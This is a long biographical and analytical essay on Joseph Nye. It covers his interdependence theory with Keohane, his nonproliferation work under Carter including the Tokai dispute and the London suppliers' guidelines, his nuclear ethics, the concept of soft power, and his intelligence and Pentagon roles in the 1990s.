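# Joseph S. Nye Jr.: Harvard scholar, government official and theorist of soft power

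## Education and the theory of interdependence, 1937–1977

Joseph Samuel Nye Jr. (19 January 1937 – 6 May 2025) was an American political scientist who wrote mainly about power, which he defined as the ability to affect others to get the outcomes one wants. He joined the Harvard faculty in 1964 and spent six decades at the university. Under President Jimmy Carter he ran US policy against the spread of nuclear weapons as Deputy Under Secretary of State (1977–79). Under Bill Clinton he chaired the National Intelligence Council, which prepares the US intelligence agencies' joint assessments (1993–94), and then served as Assistant Secretary of Defense for International Security Affairs (1994–95). He was dean of Harvard's John F. Kennedy School of Government from 1995 to 2004. Outside universities he is best known for the phrase "soft power", which he coined at the end of the 1980s. Scholars of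 international relations read him at least as much for an earlier book, *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which he wrote with Robert Keohane. In Harvard GSAS's *Sire of Soft Power*, Nye ranked it as his most important work.

### Training and fieldwork

Nye earned his BA in 1958 at Princeton's school of public affairs, which combined history, economics and sociology, then studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. His interest in Africa began at Oxford, when Ghana had just become independent. In the Rhodes Trust's *Joseph Nye*, an oral history from 2024, he recalled long conversations with a Ghanaian friend who argued that Africans would create a new type of democracy.

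Nye's thesis topic came from a Harvard seminar under two economists, John Kenneth Galbraith and Edward Mason. Mason had just led a World Bank mission to Uganda, where planners did not know how large a market to expect. Uganda alone had 8 million people, but a common market with Kenya and what is now Tanzania would have 30 million. He told the students that the answer depended on politics and that a political scientist would have to find it. Nye won a Ford Foundation grant, spent a year and a half in East Africa between 1962 and 1964, and interviewed leaders such as Julius Nyerere and Tom Mboya. In Harvard Gazette's *There were just so many things that I was curious about* (2017), Nye described the puzzle as how people reconcile what is economically rational with what is politically effective. He had hoped the common market would succeed, but his thesis, which earned him the PhD in 1964, predicted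 that it would fall apart. The three governments signed a treaty for an East African Community in 1967, but the Community collapsed ten years later.

So governments that stood to gain from cooperating might still fail to keep it up, and Nye wanted to know whether other developing countries could build common markets where the East Africans had not. That question led him to the literature on European integration, above all the work of Ernst Haas. According to Haas's theory, neofunctionalism, cooperation on a technical matter such as coal and steel creates groups with a stake in more cooperation, so it tends to spill over into neighbouring fields. Keohane and Nye (1987), in *Power and Interdependence revisited*, acknowledged a greater debt to Haas than to Karl Deutsch, the other leading theorist of regional integration. The African work also brought Nye to world politics by what he described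 to Harvard GSAS as "a side door". He thought the dominant approach was correct as far as it went but took too little account of ideas, social processes and economic integration.

### What realists assumed

That dominant approach was realism, which starts from the absence of any authority above states. With no world police force to rescue it from attack, each government has to protect its own country, and it can never be certain that a neighbour will not invade. Realists such as Hans Morgenthau, and later Kenneth Waltz, concluded that world politics is a competition among states for security and power, with force as the last resort when bargaining fails.

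Around 1970, Nye and Keohane began to question the traditional focus on relations between states. In *Transnational Relations and World Politics*, they observed that scholars who took this approach saw the diplomat and the soldier as the main agents. They wanted to bring in multinational companies, banks, foundations and other private bodies that deal with one another across borders. Hardly anyone was working on this. In *The old IPE and the new*, Keohane (2009) recalled that most economists ignored politics, while specialists in international relations dismissed economics as "low politics", minor and boring next to war and alliances.

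By 1977 Keohane and Nye had reduced realism to three assumptions: that states act as coherent units and matter more than any other actor, that force is a usable and effective instrument of policy, and that issues have a fixed order of importance, with military security at the top.

### Complex interdependence

In a later edition of their 1977 book *Power and interdependence*, Keohane and Nye (2012) open by calling interdependence a "vague phrase" for a widespread feeling that the nature of world politics was changing. They first narrow the term to contact between countries that has costly effects on both sides. A country that imports all its oil depends on the supply in a way that a country importing perfume of the same value does not.

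They then reversed the three realist assumptions and asked what politics would look like in the resulting world, which they called complex interdependence.

In such a world, many channels connect societies. Foreign ministries still talk to each other, but so do lower-level officials, companies and trade unions. A state may then stop acting as a single unit. For instance, two countries' agriculture ministries may take the same side against their own finance ministries.

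Issues have no fixed ranking, so military security does not automatically head the agenda. Energy, currency or fishing rights can each come first for a time, and much of politics consists of fighting over the order.

Force plays a smaller role under complex interdependence. Governments do not use it against one another within the region or on the issues concerned, though they may need it badly elsewhere. NATO members could quarrel over tariffs without considering war while they armed together against the Soviet Union. *PAI-C11* (2021), a student's reading notes on the afterword that Keohane and Nye added in 1989, lists four reasons why they thought the drawbacks of using force had grown for major states: the risk of nuclear escalation, resistance by people in poor or weak countries, possible damage to economic goals, and domestic opinion that would not accept the human toll.

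These conditions change how states bargain. In a realist world, a strong state can link issues, for example by using its military power to win a trade dispute. Where threats of force have lost their value, linking issues is hard, and outcomes depend more on which state has the stronger position on the issue at hand. The book tested this on the politics of money and of the oceans, and on US relations with Canada and Australia. Relations with Canada came closest to the model, and Canada often got its way against the far stronger United States.

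### Sensitivity, vulnerability and leverage

The book's other main argument was that interdependence is itself a source of power. To make this argument, the authors had to distinguish two things that are often confused in everyday talk.

Sensitivity is how much, and how fast, a change in one country imposes costs on another before that country changes its policies. Vulnerability is the cost that remains after it has changed them. Suppose two countries each import 35 percent of their oil and the price jumps. They look equally sensitive, but if one can switch to domestic fuel at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable.

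When two sides depend on each other unequally, the one that would lose less from a break has leverage because it can threaten one, openly or implicitly. Keohane and Nye called this asymmetrical interdependence. They gave vulnerability more weight than sensitivity, because a country that is only sensitive can escape by changing its policy. In the 1960s foreign speculators could hurt both Britain and the United States by selling pounds or dollars. But Washington could also change the rules of the monetary system with consequences it found tolerable, and in August 1971 it did so by ending the convertibility of the dollar into gold. Keohane and Nye stressed that their analysis of the episode had pointed to the underlying strength of the US position, although many people saw the move as a sign of American weakness.

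The 1973 oil embargo illustrates the whole argument. That October, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands. By January the price of a barrel had risen from about $3 to almost $12.

Japan was more sensitive to the oil shock than the United States because it imported nearly all of its oil, while the United States imported roughly a third. The shock still caused queues at American petrol stations, which US price controls made longer. Vulnerability depended on what each country could do next. The United States had its own oil, coal and gas, and could lift the controls or drill more, though slowly and at some expense. Japan had very little to fall back on. The producers had leverage because importers could not go without oil, while they themselves could sell less of it for months and more than make up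 the difference through higher prices. In November 1973 Japan called on Israel to withdraw from the territory it had occupied in 1967, a clear step away from the American position, and the European Community issued a similar declaration. The United States continued to support Israel, and the producers lifted their embargo against the United States in March 1974, when Israel still held most of that territory.

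Japan, the most vulnerable importer, changed its policy and the United States, the least vulnerable, did not, as the theory predicts. But this is only one episode, and Japan also had much less at stake in its relations with Israel than the United States did, which made it easier to concede.

The embargo also showed the features of complex interdependence, up to a point. Energy rose to the top of every importer's agenda. The multinational oil companies blunted the embargo by rerouting deliveries to spread the shortage across their customers, whether or not those customers supported the Arab cause, and no foreign ministry had arranged this. The United States, the world's strongest military power, did not seize the oil fields, but force still mattered. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said in an interview published in January 1975 that he could imagine using it if the industrial world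 faced actual strangulation. Saudi Arabia, the largest Arab producer, relied on the United States for protection and so had reason to limit the pressure it applied.

### Institutions

The book's third subject was international regimes, which Keohane and Nye defined as "sets of governing arrangements that affect relationships of interdependence". Examples included the postwar system of fixed exchange rates and the customary rules on who may fish or sail where. They compared explanations of why regimes change based on economic growth, the overall balance of power, power within the particular issue, and the networks of officials that form around international organisations.

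This strand led to liberal institutionalism, the school that holds that institutions and mutual dependence let self-interested states cooperate. Governments that expect to deal with each other again have a reputation to protect, and institutions make it easier to bargain and to see who is keeping the rules. Keohane developed this argument at length in *After Hegemony* (1984). The argument also bears on Nye's East African puzzle because it offers a reason why some bargains hold and others fail even when all the parties would gain.

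### The realist reply

Realists objected that a government can let oil or fish lead its agenda only while nobody threatens its survival. Keohane counts Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner as the most cogent of these early critics. Gilpin argued that multinational companies had flourished because American power had created a political order that allowed it, so transnational relations still depended on state power. Waltz had gone further in 1970 and called interdependence a myth. He argued that a country with a huge home economy could do without its trading partners fairly easily, and that great powers depended on one another less than they had before 1914.

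Keohane and Nye answered that complex interdependence and realism are both ideal types, extreme cases useful for comparison. Neither fits all of world politics, but particular regions and issues lie closer to one or the other. Relations between the United States and Canada were close to complex interdependence, while those between the United States and the Soviet Union were close to realism. Keohane and Nye had also conceded a good deal to the realists from the start. In their book, they rank military force as more effective than economic leverage but also more costly, and they warn that a state that squeezes a rival economically may provoke a military response. Their example is the American embargo on Japan in 1940–41, which Japan met by attacking Pearl Harbor.

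Some critics mistook the ideal type for the whole argument. Robert Art, who wrote on the uses of military power, acknowledged in print that he had misinterpreted the authors. In *Neorealism and Neoliberalism*, Nye (1988) corrected Richard Rosecrance, who had read the book as assigning power to one kind of world and interdependence to another. The book argued that unequal dependence is a form of power. Nye also complained that Waltz had measured interdependence by vulnerability alone and ignored the book's criticism of that narrow definition.

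Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, gave Waltz some support on this last point. Baldwin traced the usage back centuries, to an English complaint about depending on foreign countries for hemp, and found that in world affairs "dependence" had nearly always meant vulnerability, or reliance that would be costly to give up. The sensitivity meaning was newer, and Baldwin noted that Waltz had already distinguished the two in 1970. The criticism of the terminology is fair, but it doesn't refute the argument about leverage. If anything, it connects that argument to older work, since the economist Albert Hirschman had shown in 1945 that the more a country gains from trade with a partner, the more influence the partner has over it.

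Keohane and Nye were not naive, since they presented complex interdependence as an ideal type, but their theory does not predict when a dispute will move from one end of the scale to the other, which is what a government would most like to know. According to *PAI-C11*, they recognized this problem. They had defined complex interdependence partly by governments' goals and instruments, so using it to explain changes in those goals and instruments would have been circular. They also had no theory of domestic politics, where governments form their goals. Keohane later called the early empirical work "loose and sketchy", and thought their ideas about unequal dependence had assumed a hierarchy of rich and poor countries that China's growth has since upset. He also thought several of the old disputes were over, because hardly anyone now doubts that economic relations are a serious part of world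 politics or that multilateral institutions affect outcomes.

### A disputed label

Textbooks usually classify Nye under "neoliberalism", which in international relations is another name for liberal institutionalism and is unrelated to free-market economics. The Harvard Kennedy School credited him with developing it. Drezner, in *Joseph Nye, R.I.P*, was not sure Nye should get credit for coining the word, but credited him and Keohane with complex interdependence. Nye never liked the neoliberal label. His 1988 article argued for combining realism, to analyse how power is distributed among states, with liberal theory, to analyse how states deal with each other and learn what their interests are. In *The Future of Power* (2011) he called himself a "liberal realist", and he told the Harvard Gazette that sorting people into theoretical categories "stops thinking rather than advances it".

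## Nuclear policy under Carter and research on avoiding nuclear war, 1977–1989

The 1973 oil embargo also created the problem that took Nye to Washington. Governments that no longer trusted their oil supplies planned to build many nuclear reactors, then began to worry that the world had too little uranium to fuel them.

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a reactor's chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. Reprocessing extracts this plutonium from used fuel so that it can go back into a reactor. Engineers also hoped to build breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume and could in principle draw up to 100 times as much energy from the same uranium. But plutonium can also be used to make bombs. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear proliferation back?* (2024), Nye recalled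 forecasts that as many as 46 countries would be reprocessing by 1990.

The existing rules did little to prevent this. Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons and the other members promised not to acquire any. International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, known as safeguards, check that civilian plants are not used for weapons. But Article IV of the treaty gives members an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and many governments took that to cover reprocessing. India, which never joined, exploded a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a programme that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful use. France then agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany agreed to sell Brazil both reprocessing and uranium enrichment, the other route to bomb material.

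### The Ford-Mitre study

Nye took part in the Ford-Mitre study of nuclear energy, sponsored by the Ford Foundation and named after the foundation and the Mitre Corporation, a research organisation. The group published its report at the start of 1977, and its chairman, Keeny, later retraced the argument in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*.

The group thought that planners had overestimated future demand for electricity and underestimated the cost of building reactors, so the world would need less uranium than they expected. It also doubted that uranium was scarce. The price had jumped from $8 to $40 a pound after the embargo, but high prices encourage companies to mine poorer ore, which brings the price down. Until ore became much more expensive, fresh uranium would cost less than plutonium from used fuel. In its report, the group saw "no compelling reason" to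 introduce plutonium before the end of the century and recommended leaving it in the spent fuel. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1976) had already pointed out that uranium and its enrichment would account for only about a tenth of the price of nuclear electricity, so recycling could save consumers very little.

Carter liked the report so much that he gave a copy to the Japanese prime minister. Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, had asked Nye to help develop the nonproliferation policy, and several other members of the group joined the administration. The policy differed less from Gerald Ford's than Carter's campaign had suggested. According to a policy summary in the Ford Library, Ford had already decided in October 1976 that reprocessing should wait until the world could manage the risks.

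### Deferral at home, objections abroad

On 7 April 1977, Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and refused federal money for a partly built plant at Barnwell, South Carolina (Carter, 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He also slowed the breeder programme and kept the ban on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. In return, he proposed to guarantee other countries supplies of ordinary reactor fuel, so they would have less reason to make their own.

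In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987), Nye explained that if the United States thought plutonium uneconomic and dangerous, it could hardly use it while asking others to give it up. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, had asked in March what good American restraint would do if other countries went ahead anyway. According to Martinez's *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002), the administration never adequately answered him.

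Washington had shown other governments the plan in advance. Their reactions appear in a table in *State Department Views on the Partial Response to PD-8*, a set of secret memoranda from that April that went up the department through Nye. Canada and Sweden approved. West Germany called reprocessing essential and France called it a vital necessity, while Japan found the American approach too abrupt. The head of the inspection agency feared that the policy would undercut the treaty and push countries into building their own sensitive plants. According to the memoranda, Washington could not reach its long-term goals unless other suppliers and customers took part willingly.

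At home, a manager from a large nuclear company told Nye that he would do his best to get him fired. Senators from states that stood to lose facilities questioned Nye with open hostility. Other members of Congress wanted stricter rules than the administration did. They largely got them in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which passed the Senate 88–3 and the House 411–0 in February 1978. The act tightened the conditions for American nuclear exports and required the United States to renegotiate its existing agreements. Nye supported legislation but thought this act too rigid, partly because it risked settling questions he had just invited other governments to study.

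### The evaluation and the suppliers' guidelines

That study was the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. As a professor, Nye had worked on the uses of international institutions and studies, and he said he had not expected to need the idea so soon. The evaluation opened in Washington in October 1977 and ran for two years. Its eight working groups covered subjects such as uranium supply, reprocessing, breeder reactors and waste, and their findings were not binding.

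The delay was useful in itself, because governments had a reason to put off decisions until the results came in. Nye also wanted to change who made those decisions. In many countries the atomic energy ministry had handled the subject, under strong influence from industry. A large diplomatic conference would bring in foreign ministries and presidents' offices, which cared more about security. Nye was applying ideas about divided governments and contested agendas from *Power and Interdependence*.

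The countries that exported nuclear equipment had been meeting in London since 1975, and Nye twice led the American delegation in 1977. The Soviet Union would have held out longer for a rule that buyers must open all their nuclear plants to inspection, but France would never have agreed, so the group accepted a weaker rule. In September fifteen countries agreed on common guidelines, which they published through the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1978. The countries promised to "exercise restraint" in exporting sensitive facilities and to require inspection of whatever they sold. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, noted at the time that the rules covered only new exports and left the Pakistani and Brazilian contracts in place.

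### The Tokai dispute

Japan had spent about $200 million on a small reprocessing plant at Tokai and wanted to start it in the summer of 1977. Most of the fuel came from the United States, and under an earlier agreement Japan needed American consent to reprocess it. Consent would make the sacrifice at Barnwell look pointless, but refusal would humiliate a close ally whose prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, saw it as a matter of "life and death".

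The National Security Archive's *Japan Announces Policy Change on Plutonium Overhang* (2018) describes the three options the State Department prepared. Japan could run the plant as a test site for better inspections. It could reprocess a limited amount of fuel while experimenting with co-processing, which keeps the plutonium mixed with uranium and so unfit for a bomb. Or it could rebuild the plant for co-processing from the start, which would delay the opening. Carter had suggested the third option but accepted the second. Under the September 1977 deal, Japan ran the plant for two years, postponed a facility for turning plutonium into solid fuel material, and made no major move towards a second, much larger plant.

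Nye defended the compromise on security grounds, arguing that Japan was unlikely to build a bomb while it trusted American protection, so a rupture with Tokyo could have encouraged proliferation more than the plant would. He said that a sound policy "has to walk on two legs", denying countries the means to make weapons and reassuring them so that they do not want any.

### What the policy achieved

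The evaluation ended in February 1980 without the safer fuel cycle Carter had asked for. According to the National Security Archive, the participants did not rank fuel cycles by risk and found no technical way to remove the danger of reprocessing. Keeny thought the United States had moved too quickly and ended up largely isolated. *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime* (Nye, 1981) cited a more favourable verdict from the trade press, which considered the main American victory to be the finding that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors was uneconomic and, for most countries, unwise. The National Security Archive doubts that all the participants accepted even that finding. Nye later called the evaluation a success because it had put the issue on other governments' agendas and calmed the quarrel with allies, which is an easier test than Carter had set.

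The record on the disputed sales was mixed. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, shows that South Korea gave up its French plant before Carter took office, after the Ford administration threatened to withdraw American troops. West Germany confirmed its sale to Brazil on the day of Carter's statement. That deal later dwindled because Brazil could not afford it and the German enrichment process worked badly. Brazil still mastered enrichment through a secret programme.

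France at first refused to cancel its sale to Pakistan, saying it had to be a reliable exporter. Nye persuaded the American intelligence agencies to release evidence of a Pakistani weapons programme in a form that hid its source, and in the summer of 1977 he showed it to a senior French official in Paris. The official replied, "If this is true, we'll have to change our position." France cancelled the sale in 1978. Nye attributed the cancellation to this evidence, while Cleary attributes it partly to American pressure as well.

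Pakistan then sped up its work on enrichment, using stolen European designs and buying parts that it said were for textile plants. Nye believed this was inevitable after the Indian test, but that closing the first route had bought time. American aid was so small that losing it did not hurt Pakistan much. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter offered $400 million a year in new aid. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

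Nye may have given the London guidelines too much credit. In 2024 he wrote that France and West Germany suspended exports of controversial facilities soon after the London agreement. France did cancel its sale to Pakistan in 1978, but it had already renounced new reprocessing exports in 1976. West Germany did the same in June 1977, three months before the group settled the text of the guidelines.

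In the United States, prices did much to discourage reprocessing. Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the commercial industry did not return to reprocessing, as the anti-reprocessing campaigner Clements (2024) notes. The owners of Barnwell gave up in 1983. American utilities ordered no new reactors in the two decades after the study, and by 1997 uranium cost about $12 a pound, less than a tenth of its 1977 price after adjusting for inflation. Keeny was assessing his own group's work when he drew attention to these figures, but they support its forecast.

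Cheap uranium had less effect on governments that were willing to pay for reprocessing, and France, Britain, Japan and Russia all continued it. Under Reagan the United States gave Japan long-term consent to reprocess. By 2017 Japan owned 48 tonnes of separated plutonium with no clear use for it, much as a White House official had warned in 1980. Cost also mattered little to South Korea and Pakistan, which wanted plutonium for bombs. The result in those countries depended on whether the United States had a security guarantee to offer or withdraw.

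### Hawks, doves and owls

Nye returned to Harvard in 1979. Over the next few years, Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan, Reagan expanded the American arsenal, and millions of people demonstrated for a nuclear freeze. Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked a small group that included Nye to examine the danger of nuclear war, and their book *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983) angered those who wanted to abolish the weapons. The Carnegie Corporation then paid for a longer programme, the Avoiding Nuclear War Project. Its best-known book was *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* (1985), which Nye edited with Graham Allison and Albert Carnesale.

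Hawks, doves and owls differ on how a nuclear war might start. Hawks think that weakness tempts an enemy to attack, so they want more and better weapons. Doves think that threats and arms build-ups provoke an enemy, so they want fewer weapons. Owls worry most about accidents, misunderstandings and leaders who lose control in a crisis, as in 1914. Allison, Carnesale and Nye (1986), in *The Owls' Agenda for Avoiding Nuclear War*, complained that the public debate was mostly about the number and types of weapons and paid too little attention to other influences on the chance of war.

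Owls would not launch missiles on a warning that might be false or let battlefield commanders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They would also improve communication with Moscow and plan in advance how to stop a war that had begun. Nye admitted that the owls' approach could go wrong too, because safeguards that prevented a weapon from ever being used would make it useless as a deterrent.

### The conditions for just deterrence

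As an official, Nye had wondered whether his work was morally justified but had no time to think it through. He took up the question in a Harvard seminar and then in *Nuclear Ethics* (1986). Nye (2023) wrote in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* that the book's central problem, which he called the usability paradox, had not changed. Nuclear weapons deter only if there is some chance that a government will use them, but the easier they are to use, the more likely a disaster becomes.

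Nye accepted nuclear deterrence on conditions based on the just war tradition's criteria of motives, means and consequences. He argued that the motive must be self-defence, which can include defending allies but not ideological crusades. As for means, governments must never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons and must minimise harm to innocent people. As for consequences, they must reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term and their reliance on nuclear weapons over time.

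The two conditions on means can conflict. A small, accurate warhead might kill fewer civilians than a large one, but commanders are more tempted to use it because it seems more like an ordinary weapon. Nye thought that lowering the risk of any nuclear war would protect civilians better than changing the targets.

Jonathan Schell, a leading abolitionist, argued that people become guilty of extinction merely by preparing for nuclear war. Others added that nuclear war is eventually certain, however small the yearly risk. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. Nye replied that the years, unlike coin tosses, are not independent. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened both sides and made war less likely in 1963.

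He also relied on a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb, and repeated it in a newspaper column (Nye, 2022). If the risk of nuclear war is 1 percent this year and each later year's risk is 80 percent of the one before, the total for all time is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … percent, or 5 percent. Nye thought people could "live moral lives with that probability".

The arithmetic is right, but it requires the yearly risk to fall to about 0.1 percent within a decade and keep falling through every later crisis, which is a lot to assume. By the time Nye published the column, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats, the risk had evidently risen. The link he draws between years can also raise the risk, since one crisis can make the next one worse.

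### Nuclear learning

In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes* (1987), Nye asked how two hostile governments had come to follow some of the same rules. He argued that new knowledge about nuclear weapons changed how they defined their interests. He called it simple learning when a government only finds a better means to an old goal, and complex learning when it discovers that its goals conflict and sets new priorities. Such learning can lead to shared rules, which encourage further learning because officials who meet regularly to apply them exchange information. He compared five areas, including proliferation and controlling the weapons, and found that the two sides had learned more in some than in others.

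In the 1950s each superpower used nuclear technology to win friends. The United States exported research reactors under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the Soviet Union helped China. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, both superpowers came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to themselves. They negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty together and later cooperated well in the London group of nuclear suppliers. In the summer of 1977 Moscow told Washington that Soviet satellites had found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites confirmed it, and South Africa dropped the test under pressure from several governments, though it went on to build six bombs in secret.

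A realist can explain most of this without appealing to learning. Two states that have nearly all the nuclear weapons gain by keeping other states from getting them, and the Soviet Union stopped helping China as their alliance broke down. Strong evidence of learning would be a government changing its mind while its power and circumstances stayed the same. The French decision on Pakistan comes closer to that, but the claim that information was decisive rests on Nye's account. He later applied the idea of nuclear learning to cyber conflict.

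### Second thoughts in the 2020s

Nye kept most of these views. He wrote in 2023 that the United States should have promised, when tensions with Russia were lower, never to use nuclear weapons first, but that any such change now had to depend on its effect on allies. If Russia used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, he wanted the West to devastate Russian forces there by non-nuclear means to restore the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

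Nye rejected the view that Ukraine would have been safe if it had kept the Soviet weapons on its soil. Ukraine would have needed time and expertise to rework the material in them, and Russia might have invaded sooner. He called this period, when a state is close to having a bomb but cannot yet rely on it, a "valley of vulnerability". The idea was also part of his answer to Waltz, who had argued that more nuclear states would mean more caution. Nye thought this would be true only where governments were stable and firmly controlled their weapons.

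Nye's last column ran in The Jordan Times as *Will we see more nuclear proliferation?* and in the Taipei Times on 6 May 2025, the day he died. It opens almost word for word like his 1981 article, except that "three-and-a-half decades" without nuclear use have become eight. Only nine states had nuclear weapons, although John F. Kennedy had expected about 25 by the 1970s. Nye gave much of the credit to the treaty, the inspectors and the suppliers' guidelines. Their effect is hard to prove. Nye had admitted the same about deterrence in an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, saying that a "No Elephants" sign on his front door would not explain why his house had no elephants.

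In 1981 Nye feared that Washington would be too rigid about reactor fuel or would lose interest in nonproliferation. By 2025 he saw the weakening of American alliances as the main threat to the nonproliferation system. American protection had given Germany, Japan and dozens of other states a reason to do without the bomb, and he thought that the Trump administration was undermining that protection.

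## Soft power, the Clinton administration and the Kennedy School, from 1990

In the late 1980s many Americans believed their country was in decline. The historian Paul Kennedy argued in a bestseller, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), that the country suffered from "imperial overstretch", meaning it had taken on more commitments abroad than its economy could support. Others expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States in military strength and Japan to overtake it in economic strength. In his essay collection *Soft Power and Great-Power Competition* (2023), Nye recalled going to many conferences as "a lonely dissenter". He answered Kennedy in *Bound to Lead* (1990).

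The American share of world output was more than a third after the Second World War, which Nye thought was abnormal because the war had ruined the other great powers. Most of the fall was over by the mid-1970s, and the share then stayed at about 23 percent into the 1980s. No rival was strong in everything. The Soviet economy was weak, Europe lacked political unity and Japan had little military power. In Nye's view, every large state now found it harder to get its way because companies, banks and nationalist movements had gained power. He was right about the Soviet Union, which collapsed in 1991, and about Japan, whose economy stagnated through the 1990s.

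Nye still thought that counting armies and factories left something out. Other countries often went along with the United States because they liked what it stood for. He tried several names for this before he settled on "soft power", which he hoped would sound slightly contradictory to colleagues who thought of power as something "you could drop on your foot". The Oxford English Dictionary has an example of the phrase from 1985, but Nye made it a term in the study of world politics.

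### What soft power is

A government can get the outcomes it wants by threatening others or paying them, which is hard power, or by attracting and persuading them, which is soft power. If others already want what it wants, it can rely less on threats and payments.

In Nye's account, a country's soft power comes from its culture, where that culture appeals to others; its political values, if the country lives up to them; and its foreign policies, if others see them as legitimate. His 1990 list had international institutions instead of foreign policies. Soft power is much easier to lose under the later list, since a government can ruin its reputation with one decision.

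Much soft power is also outside any government's control. The film director Miloš Forman recalled that the Communist authorities in Czechoslovakia let in the American film *Twelve Angry Men* because it portrayed American institutions harshly. Czech intellectuals concluded that a country able to make such a film about itself must be strong and free.

None of this is yet power in Nye's sense, because having a resource is different from getting an outcome. The North Korean ruler Kim Jong Il liked Hollywood films, but Nye did not expect that to affect North Korea's nuclear programme. In the 1980s foreign companies admired Japanese manufacturing so much that they copied it, which reduced Japan's market power.

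Attraction can change a government's actions in two main ways. Its leaders may admire another country and follow its example, or its voters may like or dislike that country so strongly that the leaders have to take their views into account. Voters matter most in democracies, where leaders have less freedom to make unpopular deals. Nye also thought soft power suited broad aims, such as spreading democracy, better than narrow ones, such as stopping an attack.

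### A case: Turkey in 2003

Turkey's refusal to help the United States invade Iraq shows these steps in reverse, since the United States first lost soft power and then failed to get the outcome it wanted. Washington wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front. It had hard power because Turkey was a NATO ally in financial trouble, and Washington offered about $6 billion in grants as well as loans. It had also had some soft power, since about half of Turks viewed the United States favourably in surveys around 2000.

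Most Turks did not think the war was legitimate, and by the spring of 2003 only about 15 percent had a favourable view. On 1 March the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 to let American troops in, but 19 members abstained, which left the motion three votes short of the majority it needed. The American division waiting offshore had to sail to Kuwait.

Nye wrote that the unpopularity of American policy had made it impossible for the Turkish government to agree, whereas the United States easily obtained bases in authoritarian Uzbekistan. The margin was three votes, so public opinion may well have decided the matter. But Turkish politicians also feared that the war would encourage Kurdish separatism and hurt the economy, as the Gulf War of 1991 had, and they could have refused for those reasons no matter how much they liked the United States. Because Nye counted policies as a source of soft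 power, he could describe almost any refusal to support an unpopular policy as a loss of soft power, which makes his explanation less informative than it looks.

### Secrets and mysteries

Nye became chairman of the National Intelligence Council in March 1993. In *Nye Settles Into New Job*, Frank described him arriving at the CIA building at 7 a.m. and facing a heavier reading load than at Harvard.

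Nye (1996), in *Testimony of Joseph Nye*, told a commission on intelligence that he had approached the work by distinguishing secrets from mysteries. A secret is something a spy can steal, such as the size of a Soviet warhead, while a mystery is a question nobody can answer yet, such as whether Boris Yeltsin would still be president of Russia in a year. Nye thought that policymakers had asked more about secrets during the Cold War and now asked more about mysteries. Much of the best evidence on mysteries was in newspapers and universities, and analysts tended to undervalue it because it wasn't secret.

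He also wanted to make clear what an estimate depended on. Iran, for example, would need about ten years to build a nuclear weapon with its own facilities, but it could need far less if material or scientists reached it from the former Soviet Union. In his Foreign Affairs article *Peering into the future* (1994), he argued that estimates should help policymakers think about the future rather than try to predict it. Iran still had no bomb ten years later. In 2007 the council concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, a political decision that no study of its facilities could have foreseen.

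Nye thought it healthy for agencies to disagree. State Department analysts were usually optimistic because diplomats look for any chance of a settlement, while military analysts were usually pessimistic because generals have to prepare for the worst. Analysis took up less than a tenth of the intelligence budget, so he thought the government could afford some duplication.

Nye cut the council's output from about 70 estimates a year to between 40 and 45 and introduced a four-page summary for the president. He told the commission that in government an A-plus paper that arrives an hour after the meeting gets an F.

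### The Nye Initiative

In 1994 Nye moved to the Pentagon, where he had to work out what purpose American troops in East Asia served after the Soviet collapse. Economic agencies had guided Clinton's early policy in Asia, and many people in the United States and Japan thought their alliance was obsolete. The Nye Initiative was his effort to give the alliance a new purpose through talks with Japanese officials and a report on American strategy in the region.

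In that report, released in February, the Department of Defense (1995) promised that the United States would keep about 100,000 troops in the region for the foreseeable future. In its 1990 and 1992 reports, the department had expected cuts to continue through the decade. The 100,000 figure came from a 1993 review of what it would take to fight two regional wars at about the same time, for instance in Korea and the Persian Gulf. Nye was prepared to change it later, but he wanted a clear figure because governments in the region had begun to expect the Americans to leave.

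Nye had considered the alternatives. If the United States withdrew, Japan would probably rearm and set off an arms race. Regional institutions could help, but Europe had needed decades to build its own. At the Pentagon's briefing on the report, the speaker stressed that the strategy rested on alliances with individual countries, according to a transcript from the Nautilus Institute (2015). A coalition to contain China would attract few members because China's neighbours did not yet see it as a threat, and treating China as an enemy was likely to make it one. Nye wanted to secure the alliance with Japan first and then engage China from a position of strength. When friends pointed out that this was a very realist plan for a theorist of interdependence, he replied that realism and liberalism were each useful in the right circumstances.

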